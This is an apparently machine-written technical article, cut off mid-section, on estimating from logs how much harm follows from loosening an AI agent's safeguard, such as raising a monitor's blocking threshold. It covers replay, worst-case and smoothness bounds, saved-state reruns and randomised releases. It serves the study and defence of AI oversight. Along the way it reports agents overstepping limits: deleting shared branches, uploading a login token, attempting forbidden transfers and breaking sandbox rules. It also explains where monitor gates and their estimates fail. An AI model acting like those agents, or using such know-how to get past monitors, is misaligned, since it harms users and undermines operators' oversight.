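# Estimating the harm from loosening an AI safeguard before loosening it, using logged behavior

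## What is being estimated, and a worked example to follow

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, fetching web pages and sending messages, often many times in one task. Organisations that run agents commonly place safeguards between an action the agent proposes and its effect. Safeguards slow the work down and stop some harmless actions, so operators often want to loosen them, but they first want to know how much extra harm to expect. They usually have to estimate this from a log of the agent's behavior under the existing safeguards. Off-policy evaluation is the set of statistical methods for this problem, which use data collected under one way of making decisions to estimate how another would perform.

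### Three safeguards, and what loosening them means

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a version of each safeguard relevant here. Anthropic describes them in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A content filter inspects text entering or leaving the model. Claude Code's filter scans file contents, web pages and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Other filters block the text. Loosening a filter means raising the threshold at which it acts, or removing a category of text it checks for.

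A permission prompt stops the agent and asks a person to approve its next action. In its manual mode, which was the original default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Loosening this safeguard means letting some kinds of action run without approval, or having an automated classifier decide instead of a person. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of these prompts. If the prompts were removed and the agent kept proposing the same actions, at most the other 7% would turn out differently, so those are the actions to worry about.

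A limit caps how much the agent may do or spend. In the mode Anthropic describes, three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, halt the agent and bring in a human. A spending cap does the same when the agent has spent a set amount. Loosening a limit means raising the number, and the extra harm comes from steps the agent never had the chance to propose under the old limit.

Loosening a safeguard means changing it so that some actions it used to block or hold back now go ahead. The resulting harm often starts with an agent taking ordinary work a step too far. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted to restructure a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. Confirmed cases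 of such actions are scarce, and Anthropic had only 52 real ones to test its classifier on.

### Policies, harm and value

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Here, the policy includes both the agent and its safeguard, because the log records their combined behavior. Changing a threshold therefore changes the policy, even if the model behind the agent stays the same.

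The logging policy is the agent together with the safeguard in force when the log was made, and the target policy is the agent together with the looser safeguard being considered. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, call these the "behavior policy" and the "target policy", while Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, call the second the "evaluation policy". A policy's harm rate is the average number of harmful actions it would lead to per proposed action.

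The notation follows *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015), except that y measures harm instead of reward, so lower values are better. Each line of the log is a triple (x, a, y). The context x is everything known at the moment of decision, the action a is what happens next, and y is the resulting harm. In the simplest case, y is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise. When the agent stays the same and only the gate changes, it is easiest to include the proposed action in x and let a be the gate's decision to run or block it.

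The value of a policy π is then its expected harm:

V(π) = Σₓ D(x) Σₐ π(a | x) h(x, a)

D(x) is how often context x comes up, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that context, and h(x, a) is the average harm when it does. The sums run over all contexts and all actions. The operator controls only π. Replacing the logging policy's probabilities with the target policy's, while keeping D and h fixed, gives the target policy's harm rate. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate that rate from triples the logging policy generated. This is difficult because each triple records the outcome of only the action taken, so blocked actions have no recorded outcome.

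The formula makes two simplifications. First, it treats each decision as separate, although an agent's action changes what the agent sees next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines value over a whole episode of T turns, where T is the horizon. At each turn the policy chooses an action given the entire history so far, and the value is the expected total over all T turns. Second, the formula takes y as given, although somebody has to decide whether a given action was harmful. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), which covers evaluating language models from old human ratings, builds its set-up around the fact that reliable human judgments are expensive and therefore few. Many logs contain no y until a person or another model has reviewed them.

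### Why the log comes before a trial

An operator could test a looser gate directly by switching on the new rule for a random half of all sessions and counting the harmful actions in each half. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, discuss experiments of this kind for the Bing search engine's advertising system. They see value in randomisation but note that it requires a complete implementation of every proposed change, typically a couple of months of waiting, and a share of limited traffic.

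A bad variant in advertising mostly loses clicks and money, but a trial of a looser safeguard exposes users, and people who never agreed to anything, to the risk the operator is trying to measure. Liu and colleagues point to irreversible side effects when a new agent runs live. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, describe a factory robot whose untested policy could injure someone nearby, and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that running the policy may be illegal. Reading the existing log hurts nobody. The operator can then drop the proposal without a trial, or run one with some idea of what to expect.

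An estimate made from logged data describes the past. Bottou and colleagues pose the counterfactual question of how the system would have performed if the other rule had been in place while the data were collected. The operator wants to know what will happen next month, and the estimate answers that only to the extent that next month resembles the logged period. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) compares this gap to the one between testing a vaccine on young, healthy people and later giving it to the elderly.

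### Where the methods come from

The problem is much older than AI agents. It goes back to survey sampling, and language models and agents are the most recent area of work on it. de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, date modern sampling theory from a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. They single out the estimator that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, which weights each sampled unit by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a household with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten households. The result is right on average if every chance is known and none is zero. Causal inference, especially in medicine, applied similar reasoning to treatments, because a doctor sees how a patient fared under the treatment given but never under the alternative. In reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by acting, Precup and colleagues evaluated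 policies over sequences of decisions using importance sampling, a technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Online advertising supplied enormous logs and a commercial reason to use them. Dudík and colleagues note that a website can estimate the revenue from a new way of choosing ads without experimenting on its users. Uehara and colleagues observe that statisticians and reinforcement-learning researchers often did not know of each other's work, which helps explain why one estimator goes by the names inverse propensity weighting, Horvitz–Thompson and importance sampling.

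The standard warning against reading a log naively also comes from medicine. Bottou and colleagues retell a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was still lower (78% against 83%), because doctors had been sending the easier cases to the less invasive procedure. A gate also sorts cases, deliberately letting low-risk actions run and stopping the others, so the harm rate among actions that ran is a poor guide to the harm rate among those it stopped.

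### The running example

A company runs a coding agent. The agent issues a tool call for each action, such as running a shell command, editing a file or calling an outside service. A second model, the monitor, gives each call a risk score s between 0 and 1. A gate currently blocks every call that scores above a threshold of 0.80. The proposal is to raise the threshold to 0.90.

The log holds 1,000,000 calls. Of these, 12,000 have scores above 0.80 and no higher than 0.90. These 12,000 calls are the band, meaning the calls that the present rule blocks and the proposed rule would allow. The operator set a ceiling of 250 extra harmful actions per million calls before looking at any estimate.

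| Symbol | General meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | context | the user's request, the session so far, the proposed call and its score s |
| a | action | run or block |
| y | harm | 1 if the call does harm, 0 if not |
| π₀ | logging policy | the agent with a gate that blocks above 0.80 |
| π₁ | target policy | the same agent with a gate that blocks above 0.90 |
| V(π₁) − V(π₀) | extra harm per call | must not exceed 0.00025 |

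The ceiling applies to a difference between two harm rates, and that makes the problem smaller than it looks. Calls that score 0.80 or less run under both rules. Calls that score above 0.90 stay blocked under both. If the agent proposes the same calls either way, everything outside the band cancels in the subtraction. Count a blocked call as doing no harm, write q for the share of band calls that would do harm if they ran, and what remains is

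V(π₁) − V(π₀) = (12,000 / 1,000,000) × q = 0.012 × q

The proposal therefore meets the ceiling of 0.00025 if q is at most 250 / 12,000, or about 2.1%, which means that no more than roughly one band call in 48 would do harm. We don't know q because the gate blocked all 12,000 band calls.

Both conventions behind the formula can fail. First, a blocked agent does not always stop. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds another path after a mistaken block. The new path can carry its own risks. Second, the agent may propose different calls once it has more freedom, or its users may give it different work.

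### What a decision needs besides the expected number

Most of the statistical work goes into estimating the expected number of extra harms. The error rates that developers publish for their monitors are not enough to calculate it. A false-negative rate is the fraction of dangerous actions that a classifier lets through, and a false-positive rate is the fraction of benign actions that it blocks. To convert either into harms per million calls, an operator also has to know how often the agent proposes dangerous actions.

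Severity also matters, but a y of 0 or 1 doesn't capture it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. An operator could replace y with such a grade, which would make V the expected severity. But averaging the grades assumes that one 10 is as bad as ten 1s, which hardly anyone believes. Separate ceilings for different grades seem safer. The running example uses a single ceiling and counts all harmful actions equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

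The estimate is also uncertain. Hanna and colleagues argue that a good predicted value is not enough to justify running a policy, and ask for a bound that holds with a confidence level chosen in advance. For harm, the upper bound is the one that matters. A best guess of 200 extra harms would be below the operator's ceiling, but would give little assurance if 600 were almost as plausible.

The last thing to consider is the benefit the operator gives up by staying strict. If q were at its ceiling, the looser gate would release 11,750 harmless calls along with the 250 harmful ones, so an operator who accepts that ceiling is accepting one harmful action for every 47 harmless ones released. Whether that trade is good depends on how much trouble a mistaken block causes. Anthropic says that in Claude Code it causes a single retry. The cumulative effect of fewer interruptions may be larger. Anthropic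 reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use the automated check in place of prompts ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). That figure has the same weakness as the kidney-stone comparison, because it compares people who took up the new mode with people who did not, and the keenest users may have switched first.

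## What the existing logs can and cannot settle

### Why a stricter rule is easier to judge than a looser one

Suppose the company in the running example wanted to tighten its gate from 0.80 to 0.70. Every call that scored between those two figures ran, and the log records what happened, so the company could count the harms the tighter gate would have prevented. The actual proposal, however, is to loosen the gate to 0.90. The company could list the affected calls just as easily, but the log has no outcomes for them because the gate blocked all 12,000.

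Replay means applying a proposed rule to recorded episodes to find where it would have acted differently. It suits a stricter rule that ends an episode, because such a rule only cuts the recording short. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which an ungated agent takes four steps, which a monitor scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 would have ended the episode at the third step, and everything before that point would have happened as logged. A looser rule would let an episode continue past the point where the old rule intervened, and the log doesn't record what would have happened next.

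Records from commercial fraud filters are lopsided in the same way. The payments company Stripe lets merchants test a new rule for its Radar filter against their past payments. If the rule would block more payments, the merchant can see how many of the matching payments customers later disputed. But when a rule would allow more, Stripe warns that merchants have "no way of knowing" which of the blocked charges would have turned out to be fraudulent, and tells them to read through the list themselves. Lenders and bail judges have the same gap in their records. A rejected loan applicant, for example, never gets the chance to repay or default.

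### Overlap, and why a longer log does not supply it

The logs lack overlap, the condition that everything the target policy may do had some chance of happening under the logging policy. In the running example, overlap fails throughout the band because the target policy runs calls there that the logging policy had zero probability of running.

*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes ordinary gaps in overlap from the harder case of deterministic logging, in which the logging policy picks one particular action with certainty. A threshold gate that always blocks calls above 0.80 is an example of the harder case, so its logs contain no outcomes from allowing those calls. If a human reviewer occasionally approved doubtful calls, the logs would contain a few such outcomes.

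Collecting more of the same log doesn't help estimate q, the share of band calls that would do harm. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves this by constructing two systems that produce the same observed data and differ only in what the unobserved action would do. The company could estimate the size of the band more precisely from ten million logged calls, but about 120,000 of them would be blocked band calls with no recorded outcome. The paper names two remedies: an assumption that ties the unseen outcomes to the seen ones, and an intervention that gives the unseen action some probability, such as letting a small random share of band calls run.

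An operator who doesn't yet know which rule comes next would need a lot of randomness in the logs. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that, when the target policy could be anything, overlap requires the logging policy to give every action some chance. A safeguard would therefore need some chance of taking each possible action on every call, including calls that score 0.99.

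Overlap matters only where the two rules differ. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) proves that, assuming nothing about outcomes except their range, logs determine the difference between two policies if and only if the policies agree wherever the log has no coverage. In the running example, the rules differ only in the band, so only the band needs coverage. This condition is still demanding. In 15 runs on public data, there was never enough evidence for the paper's conservative procedure to certify a switch to the new policy.

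### From 0 to 12,000

If the company assumes nothing about the band, any number of its 12,000 calls could do harm, so the extra harm lies between 0 and 12,000 per million calls. Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. The operator's ceiling of 250 is near the bottom of this range but still inside it, so the company can't tell from the log alone whether the proposal would stay under the ceiling.

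The width of the range depends on the size of the band. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) combines an ordinary estimate where overlap holds with worst-case bounds where it fails, and finds the result informative when the part without overlap is small relative to the effect in the rest. By the same logic, the company could approve a band of 250 calls per million today, because it would meet the ceiling even if every call did harm, provided that the agent proposes the same calls as before. If scores are spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90, this would raise the threshold only to about 0.802.

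Operators may be tempted to replace the range with a single number, and two shortcuts come readily to hand.

One is to count every blocked attempt as a harm that the gate prevented. This picks the top of the range, 12,000, ignores the harmless calls that every monitor blocks by mistake, and assumes that an agent would have carried through whatever it attempted. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured violations with and without a block. They gave language models a simulated bank ledger, a transfer tool and a limit of $1,000 per transfer, then ran the same prompts under two regimes. In one, the software blocked forbidden transfers and logged the attempts, and in the other it let them through. On prompts that called for some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases when the software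 blocked violations and completed one in 41% when it did not. Counting every attempt in the blocking regime's log as a harm would have predicted twice as many violations as occurred without the block.

The experiment doesn't establish one half as a general discount, because it covers only one task and two older open-weight models. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a regime that let violations through. Part of the gap may come from the agent acting differently in the two regimes. In one of their printed examples, the model responded to a request for $2,000 with a single forbidden transfer under the blocking regime. Under the permissive regime, it made two transfers of $1,000, which the rules also prohibited.

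The other shortcut is to assume that blocked calls resemble allowed ones. If reviewers find that one allowed call in 1,000 did harm, applying that rate to the band gives 12 extra harms per million, well under the ceiling of 250. But the gate sorted the calls by risk, as the doctors sorted the kidney-stone patients, so the better the monitor, the more this shortcut understates the harm. With one shortcut giving 12,000 and the other 12, the operator still can't tell whether the true figure is above or below the ceiling.

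### Assumptions that narrow the range

Suppose harm never becomes less likely as the monitor's score rises, which is a mild assumption. If reviewers also find that 1% of the calls scoring just under 0.80 did harm, then at least 1% of the calls in the band would be harmful. That is at least 120 extra harms per million, while the upper end stays at 12,000. Used this way, the assumption can justify rejecting a proposal, if the rate just under the threshold is above 2.1%, but it can never justify approving one.

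Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, bound the harm by assuming that outcomes change gradually. Their assumption, Lipschitz smoothness, is that the average outcomes of two cases differ by at most L times the distance between the cases, where the analyst chooses L. To bound the harm from a blocked call, the analyst takes each allowed call and adds L times its distance from the blocked call to its estimated harm rate. The smallest result is the most harm the blocked call could do on average. The least harm is the largest result when the analyst subtracts instead of adding. Averaging these limits over the blocked calls gives bounds for the group. Khan and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, even unlimited data from the same logging policy could not produce tighter bounds.

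In the running example, let distance be the difference in score, and let the band's scores be spread evenly, so that the average band call lies 0.05 above the old threshold. With a harm rate of 1% at the threshold, and ignoring sampling error, the bounds are:

| L | Largest change in harm rate per 0.01 of score | Extra harms per million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 percentage points | 30 to 240 |
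| 0.5 | 0.5 percentage points | 12 to 420 |
| 1 | 1 percentage point | 6 to 720 |
| no limit | no limit | 0 to 12,000 |

The proposal stays within its ceiling if L is below about 0.217. Khan and colleagues recommend this approach. The analyst first finds how smooth the outcomes must be for the decision to hold, then judges whether that much smoothness is believable, instead of choosing L in advance.

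They tested the method on real data with logging policies of their own design, so they could check the answers. One test used Yeast, a standard classification dataset. The target policy picked one of four classes according to a fitted model's probabilities, and the logging policy did the same but never picked a class with a probability below 5%. In samples of 10,000, the intervals contained the true value, give or take 0.01, in about 97% of trials with L at 3 and 98% with L at 5, but in under 10% with L at 2 and none with L at 1. At those low values, the logged outcomes changed faster than the assumption allowed, and the method then gives no interval. In samples of 5,000, however, the logged outcomes almost never changed faster than an L of 2 allowed. An operator with a modest log could therefore choose an L that is too small without seeing any sign of the error.

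The other test is closer to a gate because it moves a threshold. It used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page from a single hour in 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. Khan and colleagues pretended that a more careful rule had been in force, one that showed only the more promising articles to users at or below 0.5 on a certain measure, and then estimated the effect of lowering that cut-off. Lowering it to 0.4 left 4.3% of cases without overlap, and lowering it to 0.25 left 16.8%. With L at 1, the smoothness intervals were 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds at the 0.4 cut-off and 73.5% narrower at 0.25. A model that extrapolated from the careful rule's data overestimated the click rate. For larger values of L, the smoothness intervals consistently overlapped the estimate from the site's random choices.

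Smoothness is hard to justify at a safeguard's threshold. Allowed calls give only a lower bound on L, and Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may change much faster in the region without data. The people who set the gate at 0.80 may have chosen that score because harmful calls start there. The score may also combine different kinds of call. If the monitor tends to score file edits below 0.80 and commands that delete data above it, the harm rate jumps at the threshold and no moderate L is correct. Comparing calls on several features instead of the score alone might separate the two, but with very many features most calls lie far apart and the bounds become loose again.

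Stronger assumptions can shrink the range to a single figure. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) shows that researchers can recover an average effect without full overlap if outcomes follow, for example, a linear or polynomial regression. It applies this result to designs in which a threshold decides who gets the treatment. Using this approach for the coding agent would mean fitting a curve to the harm rates below 0.80 and assuming that it continues unchanged to 0.90.

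### When a block changes what the agent does next

The bounds so far treat each call as isolated, but an agent keeps working after a call is blocked or released. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that recordings of an ungated agent cannot determine how well a gate will perform, even when the accuracy of the judge (the model that scores each action) is known exactly.

The proof compares two imaginary systems in which an agent makes two proposals and the judge gives every proposal the same score. In both systems, the first proposal breaks the rules half the time (Ray's version allows other probabilities), and if it goes ahead, the second is always harmless. If a gate blocks the first proposal, the second is still harmless in system A, but in system B it breaks the rules half the time. Without a gate, nothing is blocked, so the two systems produce identical logs.

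Suppose a gate must let no violation through. It has to block the first proposal in both systems, because the score doesn't separate good proposals from bad. In system A it can then let the second run, so it blocks an average of 0.5 harmless proposals per episode. In system B it must block the second too, which doubles the average to one. The ungated logs and judge scores are the same for both systems, so no calculation from them can yield both answers.

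A log made under a strict gate shows what an agent does after a block, but not what it would do if the same call went ahead. Two agents could behave identically as long as the gate blocks them. Once the gate allows the call, one might finish its task while the other takes several further steps that build on that call. If those steps score below 0.80, they run under either gate. The worst-case figure of 12,000 counts only the band calls themselves, so it could be too low if such steps follow.

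Ray also ran a real agent with and without gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. On 389 tasks run both ways, a gate built on a 3-billion-parameter model prevented 34 successful attacks, but 5 attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. A gate built on a 7-billion-parameter model prevented 29, but 22 succeeded only when it was on. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behavior, but chance could account for some of them if the agent's output varies from run to run. Either way, the second gate produced a net reduction of only 7 successful attacks, far fewer than the 29 it prevented.

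### Three kinds of logged episode

In their October 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues built AGENT-RISK around the point where a recording stops being informative. They replay each logged episode to find the first step at which the new rule would have acted differently, then assign the episode to one of three cases.

| Case | What the new rule would have done | Where the outcome comes from |
|---|---|---|
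| Agree | the same as the old rule at every step | the log |
| Stop | ended the episode | the log up to the stop, then a value the operator declares |
| Continue | acted differently and let the agent carry on | similar logged cases, new runs or bounds |

The harm rate under the new rule is the sum of the harmful shares from the three cases. For a rule that only stops episodes, the "continue" row is empty, so replay gives the full harm rate.

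That answer depends on assumptions that the log alone can't establish. Only the rule can change, while the model, tools, users and serving software must stay the same. Replacing the model can change the agent's behavior substantially. When Zhao and colleagues fed the inputs from 99 logged episodes to a different model, it reproduced none of the episodes. The agent must not know about the new rule in advance. An analyst must be able to rerun both rules on the recorded inputs and get a definite decision from each. The operator must also state what a stop is assumed to achieve, usually that the agent does no further harm after it.

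The estimate can depend heavily on the last assumption. For one stopping gate, replaying 1,000 episodes gave a harm rate of 0.039, and running 1,000 live episodes gave 0.030. The gate would have stopped 372 of the replayed episodes before any harm occurred. If more than about 16% of those had later led to harm in some other way, the true rate would have been above 0.10.

Replay also depends on what the log records. In the toy episode, the gate intervenes at the third step. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the episode, nobody can tell whether it came at the second step, which the gate would have allowed, or at the fourth, which it would have prevented. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this missing information on 300 episodes in a bash sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent works by typing commands. They could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping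 gate's harm rate was at most 0.064 when harm was recorded at each step, but only that it was at most 0.159 when it was not. On a second log, the bounds were 0.051 and 0.111. Collecting more episodes would not have resolved the ambiguity.

For this gate, it was enough to log the monitor's score, the harm and the cost at each step, plus the final outcome. The gate's decisions could be left out because anyone can recompute them from the scores. Rerunning the agent also requires its inputs, the random seeds and a record of how the servers processed requests. If a program can judge harm from the recorded calls alone, the timing of the harm can be worked out afterwards, as it was for all 1,200 episodes in a simulated airline booking system.

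A missing field can be just as serious a problem when the rule gets looser. In another of their examples, a gate that allows every action replaces one that blocks every action, and an action does damage only if the agent is working from stale information. If the log doesn't record whether the information was stale, it looks the same whether that happens 10% or 90% of the time, so the damage rate after the change could be either. Recording staleness would settle the rate because the example specifies what causes the damage, but few operators know the cause of harm that well.

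### Rerunning the part the log leaves open

A retry gate refuses a call and lets the agent try something else, so almost every refusal produces a "continue" case. Longer episodes have more chances for a refusal. In a log of 600 episodes with up to 40 steps each, the share of episodes that had agreed with a retry gate at every step so far fell from 77% at the first step to 57% at the last, and the log alone could only bound the harm rate between 0.043 and 0.473.

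In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues filled this gap by rerunning episodes from saved states. They recorded 7,200 ungated episodes of an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, saving the sandbox before every step with a high risk score. They defined harm as the agent executing an action that the sandbox's rules forbade, such as accessing the network. They then considered two retry gates, gate 1 and the stricter gate 2. For each episode in which a gate would have refused a call, they restored the sandbox to its state before the first such call, refused the call, and let the agent continue under that gate. They fixed their predictions before looking at live runs of the same gates.

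| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with a refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Harm rate, log plus saved-state reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Harm rate, live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Shortcut: treat each refusal as the end of the episode | 0.2445 | 0.1002 |
| Shortcut: ignore the gate | 0.3445 | 0.3445 |

The estimate for gate 2 is 0.158, or 1,140 harmful episodes out of 7,200. In 387 episodes, the agent did harm and the gate would never have intervened. In 23 more, the gate would have intervened only at the last possible step, after the harm. Reruns of the remaining episodes produced the other 730 harmful ones.

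The researchers had said they would approve a gate if, with 95% confidence, its harm rate was at most 0.25 and its task success rate at least 0.37. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, gate 2 passed and gate 1 failed, and the live runs led to the same decisions. The researchers would have approved gate 1 if they had treated refusals as stops and taken the result at face value.

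The reruns took 31,706 agent calls, about 15% of what the live tests of both gates used. A smaller live test, just large enough to reach both decisions in at least 90% of random draws, would have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns. But it would have needed less than half as many as the reruns and the original log combined, since the log took 102,779 calls. Outside a sandbox, though, the smaller live test would have put users at risk. The saved states also took up about 61 megabytes per episode. Ordinary logs don't include saved states, and nobody can add them afterwards.

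### How faithful a rerun has to be

A restored run is useful only if it behaves as the live one would have. If restoring the sandbox can change the probability of harm by up to some amount, the overall estimate can be wrong by up to that amount times the share of episodes left open. Zhao and colleagues prove that once this product is as large as the gap between the true harm rate and the ceiling, no number of reruns can reliably certify the change. For gate 2, the gap was about 0.09 and the open share about 0.39, so reliable certification would become impossible once restoration could change the probability of harm by roughly 0.23.

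The running example leaves much less room. The band is 1.2% of calls. If the true extra harm were 150 per million, the gap to the ceiling would be 100 per million, and restoration could change a band call's chance of doing harm by at most about 0.8 percentage points.

In all four of the researchers' comparisons, the harm rate was higher with live retry gates than in reruns, by 0.001 to 0.008. A gap that size hardly matters when the ceiling is 0.25, but it would make the estimate useless for a ceiling of 0.00025, even allowing for the fact that AGENT-RISK counts harmful episodes and the running example counts harmful calls. Restoring an episode partway through can also fail outright, as it did in all ten checks of an earlier version of the procedure. The later checks compared only the files the researchers tracked, so they would miss differences anywhere else.

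In a relay of two agents, how often the second agent broke the rules depended on the workspace it started from. The first agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and the second took over its workspace for up to eight more. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of 1,600 relays. In tests on the same tasks, it broke them 17.8% of the time from a clean workspace and just under 12% of the time from a saved copy of the workspace the first agent had left. The clean test overestimated the relay rate here, but it could underestimate it in other cases. Both agents broke the rules in 8.5% of relays, about four times the rate expected if their violations were independent.

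The forecast also failed when the prompt told the agent about the gate. On 400 matched tasks, a stopping gate ended 153 episodes when the prompt didn't mention it and 181 when it did. Replay from logs without the announcement was compatible with the first result but too low for the second. Although the gate intervened more often when it was announced, the harm count was 10 in both conditions. These results don't show whether the agent was anticipating the gate or merely reacting to a different prompt.

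### What carries over to a looser gate

Every log in AGENT-RISK came from an agent with no gate, so every gate the researchers tested was a tightening. The close matches between reruns and live results therefore don't show that the method can forecast a loosening. Zhao and colleagues classify judging a looser gate from a stricter log as a "continue" case, which needs either overlap or bounds.

Saved-state reruns could in principle supply the missing outcomes here too. The company would restore the sandbox to its state just before a blocked band call, let the call run, and record the outcome. But a rerun under a looser gate begins with the call the monitor flagged as dangerous, whereas a rerun under a retry gate begins with a refusal, which is harmless in itself. If the flagged call would delete rows from a production database or message a customer, the sandbox needs a stand-in for the database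 or the customer. The estimated harm rate then depends on how realistic the stand-in is, and any error in restoring the sandbox affects the step that matters most.

Zhao and colleagues advise operators to log under the most permissive safe gate and use that log to replay stricter ones. A company that already runs a strict gate in production can still partly follow this advice by running the agent with a threshold of 0.90 on disposable copies of its projects, where mistakes do little damage, and recording harm at every step. It could then replay those logs to compare any gates that stop episodes at lower thresholds. The results would apply to production only if the agent met similar tasks there and behaved the same way.

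## Letting a random few through and reweighting the outcomes

The company can get outcomes for the band by importance sampling, which means letting a few randomly chosen band calls run and counting each one as a stand-in for many others. The company has to set this up before it collects the data, because random selection can't be added to an old log.

### The procedure

1. The operator decides which blocked calls may run and gives each a release probability.
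2. When such a call arrives, the gate draws a random number and runs or blocks the call accordingly. It records the context, its decision and the propensity, which is the probability it gave to that decision.
3. Reviewers or software later record whether the call did harm.
4. The analyst multiplies each recorded harm by its importance weight, which is the target policy's probability of the decision divided by the propensity, and averages over the whole log.

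Only the band needs coverage, so the company releases nothing that scores above 0.90. Suppose it releases 5% of the band.

| Score | Chance of running, present gate | Chance of running, proposed gate | Chance of running, gate with releases | Weight if the call runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| above 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none run |

A band call that runs gets a weight of 20 because it represents itself and 19 similar calls that stayed blocked. Those 19 get a weight of zero because the proposed gate would never block them.

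### Why the weighted average is right on average

Write π_L for the logging policy, which is now the agent with the present gate plus random releases. With n logged calls, the estimate of the target policy's harm rate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = π₁(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_L(aᵢ | xᵢ)

To find its expected value, take each context and action, multiply by how often the logging policy produces them, and add up:

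E[V̂] = Σₓ D(x) Σₐ π_L(a | x) × [π₁(a | x) / π_L(a | x)] × h(x, a) = Σₓ D(x) Σₐ π₁(a | x) h(x, a) = V(π₁)

The logging policy's probability of choosing an action determines how often that action appears in the log. The same probability is the denominator of the weight, so it cancels. The derivation makes no assumption about h, so the method works without a theory of which calls are dangerous.

The cancellation fails where π_L is zero. An action that the logging policy never takes adds nothing to the sum, and because harm can't be negative, the estimate is either correct or too low. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025) prove in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* that the log can leave out actions whose outcome is zero without introducing bias, so the gate doesn't need to release calls that are certain to do no harm.

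Replacing π₁ in the weight with π₁ − π₀ gives a direct estimate of the extra harm, V(π₁) − V(π₀). Calls that run under both gates then have a weight of zero, so only the released calls count. This keeps the chance variation in harms below 0.80 out of the estimate.

### Six harmful calls in 600

Over the next million calls, about 600 of the 12,000 band calls run, and reviewers find that 6 of them did harm. Each harmful call has a weight of 20, so the estimate is 120 extra harms per million calls, about half the ceiling of 250.

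The estimate depends on which calls were randomly released. If 120 of the 12,000 calls are harmful and each has a 5% chance of running, the number of harmful calls that run has a standard deviation of √(120 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.4. The estimate multiplies the count by 20, so its standard error is about 48. Two standard errors either side of 120 gives a range of 24 to 216. That range is rough because only six harmful calls ran, and an upper confidence bound needs a more careful calculation.

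If none of the 600 calls had done harm, the estimate and its calculated standard error would both be zero. Drug researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes their usual solution, the rule of three: when n participants have no events, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/n. Here the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5%, which corresponds to about 60 extra harms per million. If the true harm rate were 0.5%, all 600 calls would be harmless about one time in twenty. The paper also recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, which is a fair question about a company's reviewers too.

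The release rate determines both how precise the estimate is and how much harm the released calls do. The figures below, except those in the last column, are again based on 120 harmful calls out of 12,000.

| Release rate | Calls that run | Expected harms | Weight | Standard error | Rule-of-three limit if no harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 1.2 | 100 | 109 | 300 |
| 5% | 600 | 6 | 20 | 48 | 60 |
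| 20% | 2,400 | 24 | 5 | 22 | 15 |

If the company releases only 1% of the band, the limit stays above the ceiling even if none of the released calls causes harm. The trial would expose people to a risk of harm and still could not justify the change. Across a million calls, the company has to release at least 1.2% of the band to have any chance of approving the proposal on this evidence.

### What a wrong propensity does

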